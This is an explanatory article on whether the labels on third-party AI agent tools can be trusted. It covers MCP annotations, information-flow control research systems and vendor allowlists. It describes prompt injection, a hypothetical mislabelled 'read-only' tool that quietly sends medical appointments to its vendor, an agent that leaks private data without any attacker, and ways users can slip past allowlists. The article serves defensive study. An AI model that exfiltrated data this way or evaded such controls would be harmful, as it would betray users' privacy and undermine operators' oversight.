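# Trusting the labels on third-party AI tools: vendor allowlists, certification and checks against the code

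## What is tool metadata, and why does an agent depend on it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps and can call outside software. The functions it can call are its tools. One might read a calendar, and another might send an email. Tool metadata is the information attached to each tool. It includes a name, a description in ordinary language, the format of the inputs and outputs, and sometimes labels, which are structured claims such as "read-only" or "private" that other software can act on. Whoever wrote the tool normally wrote the metadata too. An agent has far less reason to believe metadata written by a stranger than by a colleague, but it receives both in the same format and has very little other information about the tool.

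Agents often get outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to discover and call tools offered by separate programs. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and the project has since moved to the Agentic AI Foundation. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. A server is a program that offers tools, and a vendor is the person or organisation that writes or runs it. The server runs either on the user's own machine or remotely, on the vendor's. A client is the AI application that connects to servers, shows their tools to the model and passes on the model's calls. An operator deploys the agent and decides which tools it may use.

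### One call from start to finish

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that governs tools, uses a weather tool as its running example. The client first sends the server a `tools/list` request. (The July 2026 release removed the opening handshake, so this can be the first message.) The server returns a list that includes a tool named `get_weather`, with a one-line description of its purpose and a note that it needs one piece of text, a city name or zip code. The reply also specifies how long the client may keep the list before asking again, five minutes in the example.

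The client then includes these entries in the text the model reads before it answers. Suppose the user asks about the weather in New York. The model compares the request with the descriptions it has, chooses `get_weather`, and outputs that name and the argument "New York". The client sends both to the server as a `tools/call` request. The server runs its code and returns a line of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The client passes this text to the model, which writes the reply.

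The server does not send its code to the client. When the client requests a forecast, the server might only look up the weather, or it might also record the user's location and pass it to an advertiser. The client receives the same text either way. The operator cannot inspect a remote server's code unless the vendor publishes it, and even then must rely on the vendor's assurance that the published version is the one running.

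The model picks tools by reading their descriptions. According to Model Context Protocol's *The New MCP Roadmap* (2026), a client that connects to a server with a hundred tools loads the whole catalogue into the model before the user asks anything, and the model's choices tend to get worse as the list grows. The protocol's maintainers are working on a way for servers to reveal their tools gradually.

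A full entry can hold a name, a display title, a description, icons, an input schema, an output schema and annotations. A schema formally defines the shape the data must have. Schemas are the only part of the entry that a client can readily check for itself. If the output schema requires a number and the server returns a paragraph, the client can detect the mismatch and reject the result. The description and annotations concern what the code does, which the exchange between client and server does not reveal. Even a server's self-reported name is weak evidence of who runs it because, according to the standard, such names need not be unique.

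### Four hints that assume the worst

Annotations are MCP's own labels for tool behaviour, added in the March 2025 revision. They consist of a display title and four yes-or-no values. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for the official C# software development kit, gives the most exact definitions.

| Annotation | What "true" claims | Value to assume if it is missing | What a client might do if it is true |
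|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool creates, updates and deletes nothing in any system | false | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, where "false" would mean it only adds | true | Warn the user before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an unpredictable range of outside parties, as a web search does | true | Examine the output for untrusted content |

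`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` matter mainly for tools that change something. A vendor who offers a tool for reading a calendar might therefore publish an entry like this one:

```json
{
  "name": "list_events",
  "description": "List calendar events for one day",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "day": { "type": "string" } }
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true, "openWorldHint": false }
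}
```

If the last line is missing, a client should assume that the tool modifies data, may destroy it, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. These defaults are cautious because a client cannot tell whether the vendor omitted `readOnlyHint` because the tool writes data or because nobody got round to adding it. Clients meet many tools without annotations, which are optional so that servers are easier to write. If clients assumed that such tools were safe, they would run even the ones that write data without asking the user, whereas the cautious defaults add a prompt.

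The pessimistic defaults guard only against missing annotations. If a vendor sets `readOnlyHint: true`, any client that trusts the annotation will relax its checks, whatever the code does. The defaults also depend on clients applying them. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, reported that many servers ship without annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

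Even an honest vendor may be unsure which value to set. Other people can send invitations to a calendar, and researchers have shown that malicious text in the description of a Google Calendar event can steer an agent that also has a tool for running code. Yet a reasonable vendor could defend setting `openWorldHint` to false, as the entry above does, because a calendar looks like a closed domain. Whether "external" means outside the company's network or outside the user's machine depends on where the server runs, which the vendor may not know when writing the label.

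### Hint or contract

Reviewers of the original proposal for annotations raised the trust problem. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, said the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including the display title.

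The standard settled on a compromise. Every annotation is a hint that isn't guaranteed to describe the tool accurately. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and it is up to each client to judge how far it can rely on a particular server's annotations. The C# reference page comes closer to Hosmer's view, with a rule that clients should never base a decision about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

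That answers Spahr-Summers only by raising the question of which servers to trust. A client that already knows can use the flags, but the flags can't help it find out. Hungerford and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that, in practice, most clients treat installing a server as the sign of trust and make no finer distinction. A user who installs a stranger's server therefore also agrees to trust its labels, perhaps without noticing.

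Hungerford and colleagues separate hints from contracts. A hint informs a decision and should still be useful even when some vendors get it wrong. A display title meets that standard easily, since the worst outcome is a bad name on a screen. A contract is a promise that something else enforces. An operator who needs certainty that a tool cannot send data out needs a network rule or a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can reach), which works no matter what the vendor wrote. The developer gyorgy, in *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, describes people mistaking hints for contracts. They read annotations, which the server's author writes, as if they were Unix file permissions, which the operating system enforces.

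`readOnlyHint`, the best-known annotation, fits this test poorly. It is officially only a hint, but its main use, letting a client skip a confirmation prompt, is sensible only if the hint is true. Hungerford and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the flag unusable when it comes from an untrusted server. Yet they also advise that any proposed annotation whose usefulness depends on its being true belongs in another layer of the system.

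The standard recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. The obvious alternative to trusting labels is to ask that person every time, but people who see too many prompts stop reading them. Trusting the labels is appealing because it could limit prompts to the calls that need them.

By March 2026, contributors had filed five separate proposals for new annotations or something close to them. Three would each add a single flag, for secrets, unsafe output or trust. A fourth would add a broad set aimed at governance and user experience. The fifth and most developed, from engineers at GitHub and OpenAI, concerns trust and sensitivity. Sam Morrow's summary of it, posted under Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, describes marks on the results a tool returns, for instance that an item is private or shows signs of malicious activity, and rules for carrying those marks through a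 session. Today's annotations describe a tool once, in advance, so they cannot distinguish a harmless search result from a confidential one. The proposed marks could, though the server would still supply them.

None of this has reached the standard. An interest group on annotations has existed since April 2026, but under Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, it can only make recommendations. Annotations are not among the five priority areas in the August roadmap, and reviewers spend their time on those areas first. In late November, the Model Context Protocol index of accepted and final proposals contained none of the annotation proposals, and the draft of the protocol's next version leaves the rule on untrusted annotations unchanged.

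### Following the data

Even an honest label on a single tool also can't settle whether the tool is safe, because that depends on what other tools the agent has. A tool that searches a user's private email becomes dangerous when the agent can also read untrusted content and send messages out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta". Language models follow instructions they find in what they read and cannot reliably tell the user's from an attacker's, so a sentence planted in a web page can make the agent fetch private data and post it elsewhere. Users routinely mix tools from several servers in one session, and no single vendor can know what the others offer.

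Information-flow control is an older idea that fits this problem well. It puts labels on the data as well as on the programs, follows those labels as data moves, and blocks flows that break a rule. Dorothy and Peter Denning were writing about certifying programs for secure information flow in 1977. In the simplest version there are two levels, public (0) and private (1). Anything derived from several inputs takes the strictest of their labels:

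L(output) = max(L(input₁), …, L(inputₙ))

A tool with clearance C may receive data labelled L only if L ≤ C. An email tool that reaches outsiders has clearance 0, so it cannot send a summary of nine public events and one private event. Applying the rule requires no judgement about what the summary says, so clever wording cannot change the result. Labels are harder to track in an agent because tool results usually accumulate in the text the model reads, where any of them can influence anything the model writes afterwards. On a strict reading, one private result makes all later output private, and the agent can no longer use the email tool. Researchers have looked for less restrictive versions, for example by hiding sensitive values from the model or tracking labels more finely within the text, but all of these still need correct labels to start from.

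### Labels as a requirement

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (January 2026) consider where those labels should come from. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts using three tools, which list events, change an event and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that conflicts with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment, even though no attacker is involved and each tool works as intended.

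Doshi and colleagues want a guarantee against leaks, rather than a second model that reads outgoing mail and stops anything sensitive. They object that such a filter might miss what an appointment's title implies or block harmless messages, and that in some settings even a rare leak is unacceptable. They start with a method from safety engineering, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which the designer lists the people affected, what each of them values, the losses they could suffer, and the system behaviours that could cause those losses. For the calendar, this yields two precise rules. The agent must not email an event's details to anyone who isn't attending, and it must email every attendee after every change to an event. Banning email outright would break the second rule.

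To enforce rules like these, software outside the agent has to intercept each call and know what kind of data is going to what kind of tool. MCP's optional hints cannot supply that reliably, so Doshi and colleagues propose making labels mandatory. Every server would have to declare at least:

- the tool's capabilities, such as read-only, read-write or execute;
- the confidentiality of its data;
- the trust level of its output, meaning whether it is verified or untrusted.

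The software can then apply the central rule automatically, blocking data labeled "private" from flowing to any tool with the "external write" capability, regardless of the model's reasoning. If a server returns "unsure" for whether something is personal information, the software can ask the user. Safe flows proceed without a prompt.

Doshi and colleagues tested the design in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in logic, whose analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found a sequence that leaked private data into an external email. With the rules, it found no violation, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and still let the agent do some useful work. However, the test covered only a model of one small agent, and Doshi and colleagues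 left building the software to intercept real calls to future work. The result also depends on the labels being true, because the model takes them as given. If a vendor marks private data as public, that data can leak without breaking any rule.

Making a label mandatory does not ensure that it is accurate, because a vendor can fill in a required field with false information. Doshi and colleagues briefly acknowledge this gap. They think the metadata for in-house tools can likely be trusted, but that an open market will need additional mechanisms to establish trust, especially if agents one day find new tools there by themselves. They mention that companies could restrict agents to tools from trusted vendors, or require someone to certify the labels before a tool is integrated. They see verifying some of the metadata against the tool's implementation as a more distant possibility.

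## What does a wrong or missing label do to an agent's safety rules?

Suppose the calendar agent also has a tool called `format_agenda`, published by a vendor the operator has never heard of. The vendor labels it read-only. Its code turns a list of events into a table, but also sends every event it receives to a server the vendor runs.

The operator enforces Doshi and colleagues' rule, which keeps private data away from tools that write externally. The enforcement software works perfectly. A user asks for tomorrow's schedule in a readable form.

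1. The agent calls `list_events`. The result includes a medical appointment, so the software marks it private (1).
2. The agent proposes to pass those events to `format_agenda`.
3. The software looks up the tool's capability, finds "read-only", and gives the tool clearance 1, because a tool that cannot write externally may receive anything.
4. The software compares the two numbers. Since 1 ≤ 1, the call goes ahead.
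5. The vendor's server receives the appointment, and the user receives a neat table.

With the tool's true clearance of 0, the software would have blocked the call at step 4. The log shows a private input, a read-only tool and a permitted call, so an auditor would find nothing wrong.

Inspecting the output would not help either. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each call before the tool runs and again when the result comes back. The second check can catch a tool that returns more sensitive data than its vendor declared, but here the returned table is exactly what the user wanted, and the stolen copy went somewhere else. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that the first check is "inherently bounded by the tool's static declaration".

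If a tool is wrongly labeled read-only, the user might never see an approval prompt. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code runs read-only tool calls without approval (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*), and a client with that policy might accept the vendor's label without checking it.

### Which direction of error is dangerous

Write L for the true sensitivity of some data and C for the true clearance of a tool, and L′ and C′ for the values on their labels. The operator wants L ≤ C. The software can only check L′ ≤ C′. Suppose every labelling error is on the cautious side, so that L′ ≥ L and C′ ≤ C. Then for any call the software permits,

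L ≤ L′ ≤ C′ ≤ C

and the call really is safe. Cautious errors never cause a leak, however many of them there are, though they do block calls that would have been fine. An error in the other direction breaks the chain, as it did for `format_agenda`, where C′ was 1 and C was 0. The same reasoning covers trust, with "untrusted" as the cautious value.

| Label | Dangerous error | Error that causes needless prompts or blocks |
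|---|---|---|
| Capability | "Read-only" on a tool that sends data out | "External write" on a formatter that works entirely offline |
| Confidentiality | "Public" on a medical appointment | "Private" on a list of bank holidays |
| Trust level | "Verified" on text from a web page that anyone can edit | "Untrusted" on the output of a calculator |

Some dangerous errors do more damage than others. A false capability label leaks only the data that the agent passes to that one tool. A false "public" label stays attached to the data, so every later check on that data is wrong too, and the data can leak through a correctly labeled email tool. A false "verified" label lets a stranger's text steer the agent, which puts every action the agent can take at risk.

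Two labels can also fail together even when each looks defensible alone. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a messaging service with two tools. One sends messages and may handle private data, and the other reads back sent messages and labels them public. If the agent sends the user a private note through the first tool and then fetches it through the second, the note is labelled public.

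Overly cautious labels do more than irritate users. A needless block on email would break the calendar agent's other rule, on notifying attendees. False alarms also tempt people to loosen labels. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework, in which fixed rules over labels decide which calls go through and the agent can't override them. In a test on ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked two. In both, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia, whose output was labelled "unfiltered", and then tried to record health data or register an appointment.

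Wikipedia's "unfiltered" label was right, because anyone can edit Wikipedia and the labelling instructions from Ji and colleagues put everything from public channels under "unfiltered". They suggest labelling it "trusted" in a real deployment, which would remove two false alarms by letting an edited article influence what the agent writes into a health record.

### Lies, mistakes, vague labels and missing labels

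A dishonest vendor chooses which label to falsify, so the error will be a dangerous one, on a tool that receives data worth stealing. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to safety on an open market. If a labelling process gets 99 tools in 100 right but the remaining tool belongs to an attacker, it gives little protection.

An honest labeling mistake can make a tool look safer or riskier than it is, and one that makes it look safer does the same damage as a lie. For example, the vendor of `format_agenda` might have added a crash-reporting library that uploads the tool's inputs and forgotten to update the label. The appointment would still end up on an outside server.

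Problems caused by vague labels are harder to identify, because the label may not be false. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) mentions a tool that searches the public web. The tool returns public information, but a search may have effects that outsiders can see, such as a change in a website's analytics. Most people would call this tool read-only. Yet if the agent searches for a clinic that treats the user's condition, the query sends private information outside the operator's system. The "read-only" label describes whether a tool changes anything, while a privacy rule has to be based on where the tool's input goes.

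SEAgent's sensitivity scale has a similar problem, because two honest labellers could rate the same tool differently and so change whether a safety rule applies. One SEAgent rule stops the agent from emailing data from tools labelled both "personal" and "high sensitivity". In the published criteria, "high" covers operations that may cause irreversible harm, financial loss or danger to the user. A careful person could decide that reading a medical record is only "moderate", and then the email rule would not apply. The instructions for the language model that assigns the labels also count reading private data as "high", so the rule would apply.

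A missing label is the only one of these faults that software can detect without any information about the tool. Designers have to choose how the software should respond, and current systems handle it differently.

### Who writes the labels

In much of the research, people write the labels by hand. RTBAS, a system that Zhong and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon, relies on the agent's developer to supply labels for the data and a policy for each tool. They call this an open problem that "will likely be a burden upon the agent developers". For their own tests, they labelled the tools in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, office and messaging tasks. They marked text from external sources as low integrity, meaning low trust, and required high integrity for tools with serious side effects, such as sending money. This is manageable for a few dozen simulated tools whose workings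 are known. An operator who connects a stranger's remote server has only the vendor's description, so a label the operator writes by hand may be no better than the vendor's own.

Sometimes the user sets a label in the middle of a task. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia that can ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which changes its label to trusted. In their example, an email contains a ten-item to-do list, and endorsing it replaces ten separate approvals with one. But if the email contains a planted instruction, that single mistaken approval covers everything that follows.

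Ji and colleagues would prefer the labelling to be done by developers or service providers, who have access to internal specifications. This is sensible if the provider is honest. Those specifications were often unavailable for their tests, so they had a language model propose labels and people correct them.

AgentArmor, a ByteDance system described by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *AGENTARMOR*, automates more of the labelling. Its labeller extracts the parameters from a tool's description, classifies each as data or a reference to data, determines whether the tool reads or writes, and traces how the return value depends on the inputs. It then assesses the risk and assigns confidentiality and integrity levels. Another component labels tools that first appear while the agent is running, with no human involved. Wang and colleagues evaluate the whole system by how many attacks succeed,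 how many tasks the agent completes, and how often the system detects attacks or raises false alarms, but none of these measures isolates the accuracy of the labels.

### What the measured accuracy means

Ji and colleagues did test the labelling step separately. They gave OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators the descriptions, inputs and outputs of 80 tools from a benchmark called InjecAgent, and had each label the tools independently on five attributes. They then computed Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that corrects for luck:

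κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which the two sides agree, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Attribute | What it describes | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Whether the tool acts locally, externally or on physical devices | 1.00 |
| Integrity | Whether its output may contain malicious content | 0.92 |
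| Action | Read, write or execute | 0.89 |
| Privacy | Whether its output contains personal data | 0.87 |
| Sensitivity | How much harm the operation could do | 0.77 |

The score of 0.95 for all attributes together is higher than four of the five individual scores, probably because pooling labels from unrelated scales makes chance agreement rarer. The individual scores are more informative. The lowest is for sensitivity, which several of SEAgent's rules depend on. In one case, the model rated a tool that opens web pages "low", while the human annotators chose "moderate" because the tool could facilitate phishing. SEAgent's rule against injected instructions covers only tools rated "moderate" or "high", so it would not have applied to this tool under the model's label.

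These scores measure whether a model and a person draw the same conclusions from the same text, not whether those conclusions are true of the code, which neither of them saw. Suppose the vendor describes `format_agenda` as taking a list of events and returning a table, but the tool also sends its input to a stranger. A model and a human reviewer who read only the description would both reasonably label the tool local, read and low sensitivity, and the κ calculation would count this as agreement. The people who made the benchmark also had no reason to deceive anyone about their tools, whereas a vendor on an open market may have one.

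A more capable model would not solve this. It might notice something odd, such as a formatter that asks for a web address, but it can't recover a fact that the vendor left out. A human reviewer who reads only the description can't supply that fact either. Ji and colleagues skipped labelling for another benchmark, from Amazon Web Services, because it described what its tools were for without giving their targets, data sources or code. Many third-party tools will come with equally little information.

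AgentArmor has two partial defenses against wrong labels. It scans tool descriptions for planted instructions, which could otherwise control what the labelling model writes, but the scan would miss a description that is merely false. More usefully here, it also sets labels by where a tool comes from. Output from an external public tool gets low integrity by default, and the tool's parameters get medium confidentiality. AgentArmor doesn't allow data to flow to a lower level of confidentiality, so an appointment marked "high" should not be able to enter `format_agenda`, however innocent the tool's description. But data without a label of its own defaults to medium, so an unlabelled appointment would pass.

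### What these defences assume

The designers of these systems openly acknowledge that they rely on trustworthy tools. Costa and colleagues, who built FIDES at Microsoft, assume that "tool descriptions are trusted and public". Kolluri and colleagues, who built Prudentia on top of FIDES, write that "the tool implementations are trusted" and say earlier systems assume the same. A guarantee needs both the description and the implementation to be trustworthy, because relying on the description protects nobody if the code does something else.

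The others make much the same assumptions. In RTBAS, attackers "cannot modify the implementation of a tool". Wang and colleagues exclude "a tool that lies about its output". Ji and colleagues assume that tools come from "a trusted SDK", a software kit whose supplier the operator already trusts. Kravchenko and colleagues treat the responses of unvetted third-party tools as untrusted, but they assume that each tool's contract, which declares what the tool returns, does and requires, is accurate.

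Assuming correct labels is reasonable for the problem these researchers set out to solve. They mainly defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a legitimate tool fetches. In that setting the results are strong. SEAgent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39% to zero, and RTBAS stopped every targeted attack in its tests on the same benchmark, with a 2% loss in completed tasks. But the security tests by Ji and colleagues address a question that begins "Given proper labels", and Kolluri and colleagues say that such guarantees hold "when data is appropriately labeled and policies are correctly specified". An operator who installs tools from strangers can't count on a zero success rate for attacks unless those conditions also hold.

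RTBAS, by Zhong and colleagues, can tolerate wrong guesses by its model, but a wrong label can expose private text. The model guesses which parts of the conversation matter for the next step, and RTBAS combines the labels of those parts into a limit. It then hides everything more restricted than that limit before the agent continues. If the guess is wrong, the agent may lack information it needs or ask for an unnecessary confirmation, but text labeled above the limit stays hidden. A private message labeled "public" is never above the limit, so RTBAS doesn't hide it.

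A false label can also inflate an agent's measured autonomy. Kolluri and colleagues measure autonomy partly by human-in-the-loop load, the number of calls in successfully completed tasks that violate the policy and so need a person's approval. On AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced this load by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES, partly by showing the agent each tool's policy so that it could plan around likely violations. This spares people unnecessary prompts if the labels are correct. But a false label makes a tool that should need approval count as compliant, which also lowers the load. An agent looking for routes without violations may even favour the mislabelled tool.

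### Treating a missing label as unknown

When a tool has no label, the simplest response is to assume one. RTBAS treats unlabelled text as public and trusted, the most permissive combination. This keeps the agent working but lets it send unlabelled private data anywhere. MCP's defaults for missing annotations tend to be more cautious. With cautious defaults for data labels, a single weather forecast from an unlabelled tool could stop the agent from using its email tool for the rest of the task.

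Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra (APPA) labels data with a level of trust and the set of people allowed to read it. When an unannotated tool returns something, APPA records the result as an unknown source rather than guessing a label or assigning a middle level of trust. It keeps this record separate from the labels it has already established. The agent can keep reading, summarising and calling other tools as long as no check requires the missing value.

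Suppose the agent now tries to email the schedule, with the forecast, to a client. The email tool requires that the client be allowed to read everything that went into the message, so the software can no longer leave the label unknown. It looks for a *cast*, a procedure the operator registered in advance for turning an unknown into a definite label. A cast might use a classifier. Each cast has a ceiling, the most permissive label it may assign, which limits the damage a faulty classifier can do. If no cast applies or the cast fails, APPA refuses the call.

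Kravchenko and colleagues prove that this method is conservative, meaning that any check that passes would also have passed with complete labels from the start. The proof assumes that every cast returns a label at least as restrictive as the true one (the condition L′ ≥ L from earlier). A cast that returns too permissive a label lets data through just as a false label would, up to the cast's ceiling. APPA has the advantage of postponing the labelling decision until it matters, when there is an actual piece of data to examine, but the decision still has to be correct.

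It is less clear how much unknown labels reduce an agent's usefulness. In 1,320 test runs with APPA's protections on, Kravchenko and colleagues saw no successful attacks, and the agents completed between 64% and 91% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, model and prompts. Those figures are for the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of unknown labels. There is a hint in another of their experiments, where an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of tasks on a set of simulated corporate workflows, but only 35% without the feature that tells it which approved steps would clear a block. An unknown label with no applicable cast can leave an agent similarly stuck, so an operator who adds many unannotated tools and few casts should expect many unfinished tasks.

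A missing label can also leave a tool's inputs unchecked. APPA applies its unknown label to what an unannotated tool returns, but the limits on what may go into a tool come from the requirements in its contract. If the vendor of `format_agenda` had supplied no labels, the software might have had no input requirements to check before it sent the appointment. To prevent this, the operator would have to write a requirement for the tool by hand or refuse to send private data to any tool without a contract.

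## What does an allowlist of approved vendors guarantee?

The medical appointment would have stayed private if the operator had kept out the vendor of `format_agenda`. With an allowlist, the client refuses to run or connect to any server that isn't on a list of approved ones. Doshi and colleagues mentioned this option for open markets, and organisations can already buy products that provide it.

An allowlist guarantees only that a server's name, web address or launch command matches an approved entry. It blocks servers that don't match, but it doesn't examine what a server does or whether its labels are true. Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code includes such controls, reviews the servers in its own directory against listing criteria but says it does not security-audit any MCP server.

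### How the lists work

GitHub has offered two kinds of allowlist for Copilot, its coding assistant. In the older kind, a company hosts its own registry (a catalogue of servers) and turns on a policy called "Registry only". According to GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (November 2025), clients checked remote servers by name and web address but local ones by name alone. GitHub's current documentation, *MCP private registry enforcement*, describes only a check on the name or ID, which users can bypass by editing a configuration file. The feature is still in preview, and its development is not a priority, according to GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company*.

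GitHub now recommends the newer kind, which GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* announced in August 2026. An administrator writes the rules in a file called `managed-settings.json`. Copilot fetches the file whenever a user signs in and refreshes it hourly, as GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) explains. Users can't override it. A short version might look like this:

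```json
{
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://mcp.agenda.example/*" },
    { "serverCommand": ["npx", "-y", "agenda-tools"] }
  ],
  "deniedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://mcp.agenda.example/beta" }
  ]
}
```

Each entry identifies a server in one way: by its address, by the command that starts it, or by its name (`serverName`).

Claude Code lets users connect any server by default. Administrators can restrict this with lists that use the same three kinds of entry, but the lists only filter the servers users have configured. Administrators can instead install a file called `managed-mcp.json` on each machine, which contains complete definitions of the approved servers and which users can't change. Claude Code then loads only those servers, apart from a few exceptions the administrator can allow.

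### One server, three rules

Suppose the operator has approved the vendor of `format_agenda`. The vendor offers the tool through a remote server it runs at `mcp.agenda.example` and in a package, `agenda-tools`, that users can run on their own machines. Users start the package with `npx`, a program that downloads and runs JavaScript packages.

A rule that matches the name "agenda-tools" gives almost no protection, because whoever writes the configuration chooses the name. A user can give that name to an unapproved server, and the client will let it through. GitHub describes name matching as a convenience, and Anthropic says it is "not a security control". Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* warns that a name does not verify the command, the endpoint or the publisher. A name rule can still stop an employee who installs an unlisted server without trying to get round the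 policy. In both products, once the allowlist contains an address rule, every remote server must match an address rule, not just a name. Command rules have the same effect on local servers.

An address rule is much stronger. The user can call the server anything, but the connection must go to `mcp.agenda.example`, and over HTTPS only someone who controls that domain should be able to answer. The client still has to compare addresses carefully. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, Copilot first converts both the rule and the server's address to a standard form, so a host written as `%65vil` counts as `evil`. Administrators can also overlook ports. In Claude Code, a rule for `https://mcp.agenda.example/*` covers only the default port. This makes an allowlist stricter, but the same rule in a denylist would not block a server on port 8443.

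An address identifies who runs the server, but not what their software does. The vendor can replace the code behind `mcp.agenda.example` at any time, and the rule will still match. The rule also wouldn't have stopped `format_agenda` from copying appointments on its first day, because the vendor's own server was doing the copying. Wildcards can also approve more people than the administrator intended. On a platform where anyone can rent a subdomain, a rule for `https://*.hosting.example/*` approves every customer.

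A command rule, which looks the most exact of the three, fixes the text of a command but not necessarily the code it runs. The client compares the command and each argument in order, so one extra flag breaks the match. But `npx -y agenda-tools` names no version, so the same command can start different code after the vendor publishes a new release. GitHub's sample settings allow `@playwright/mcp@latest`, which specifies the newest version. An administrator can instead write a version number into the rule. Docker is stricter and requires every entry in its catalogue of MCP servers to name an exact commit, meaning one particular state of the source code.

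Environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts, can also change which code runs. Claude Code's allowlist check does not compare them, and Anthropic warns that some of them change what Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, loads at startup. A user could therefore run the approved command and load something else along with it. Administrators can prevent this by defining the server, including its variables, in `managed-mcp.json`. The coding agent Amp instead blocks servers that set such variables or use options that fetch packages from elsewhere, according to its *MCP Registry Allowlist*. However, Amp approves a package's name rather than a specific version, so an update still passes.

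| What happens | Name rule | Address rule | Command rule with no version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user gives a stranger's server the approved name | Runs | Blocked | Blocked |
| The vendor changes the code it hosts or publishes | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| The tool copies appointments to the vendor despite its "read-only" label | Runs | Runs | Runs |

### When lists conflict or fail to load

In both products, deny rules override allow rules, so a server on both lists stays blocked. GitHub exempts its own built-in servers, which administrators can't block this way.

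The two products differ more when several allowlists apply at once, for example one from the company's device management and another from a settings file. Call the allowlists A₁ to Aₙ and the denylists D₁ to Dₙ. GitHub permits the servers in

(A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ) − (D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ)

which means that every allowlist must include the server and no denylist may. Claude Code, by default, permits the servers in

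(A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ) − (D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ)

so one allowlist is enough. One of those lists can be the user's own. If the company allows only its calendar and email servers, a user can add `agenda-tools` to a personal settings file and run it anyway. To prevent this, the administrator has to turn on a separate setting, `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`. An administrator who copies a working Copilot allowlist into Claude Code and overlooks that setting has a list that any user can extend.

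An empty allowlist blocks every server that users add, but a missing allowlist permits every server unless a deny rule blocks it. Built-in servers still run under an empty allowlist in both products, and Claude Code also exempts most servers that the organisation supplies.

GitHub says its policies "fail closed", so Copilot blocks a malformed or unverifiable configuration. But if a client can't download the current policy, it may use an older copy, which could still approve a vendor that an administrator has just removed. Administrators can require a fresh download at startup to avoid this. Copilot's features in Visual Studio Code then stay blocked until the download succeeds, so developers can't start using them offline.

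Amp makes a similar trade-off. If a machine can't reach the registry, Amp blocks every MCP server it would otherwise start. An attacker therefore can't knock the registry offline to get a server approved, but an ordinary outage also leaves everyone without their tools.

If Claude Code finds `managed-mcp.json` but can't parse it, the approved servers don't load and a diagnostic message reports the error. If the administrator saved the file in the wrong place, Claude Code never reads it and keeps loading users' own servers as if there were no policy. Anthropic recommends testing the setup by trying to add a new server on a managed machine and seeing whether Claude Code refuses.

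An allowlist also controls only the software that enforces it. GitHub enforces its lists in the Copilot app, Copilot's command-line program and Visual Studio Code. Visual Studio Code can also host sessions of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, but neither can enforce Copilot's settings. Microsoft turns both off by default wherever managed settings apply, and warns that administrators who turn them back on lose the MCP controls in those sessions. In some of GitHub's own cloud sessions, the lists don't cover servers that a repository defines in a custom agent profile.

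### Who is behind a server's name?

An administrator needs to know who publishes a server before adding it to an allowlist. The MCP Registry, a public catalogue of server metadata whose backers include Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft, identifies publishers by tying each server's name to a GitHub account or a web domain.

The Model Context Protocol's publishing instructions describe the procedure. To publish `io.github.alice/weather-server`, the publisher has to log in to GitHub as alice. To publish a name that starts with `com.example`, the publisher creates a pair of cryptographic keys and places the public one in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website. The publisher then signs in with the private key, and the registry checks that the two match. For GitHub organisations, the registry now lets only owners publish under the organisation's name, whereas previously any member could.

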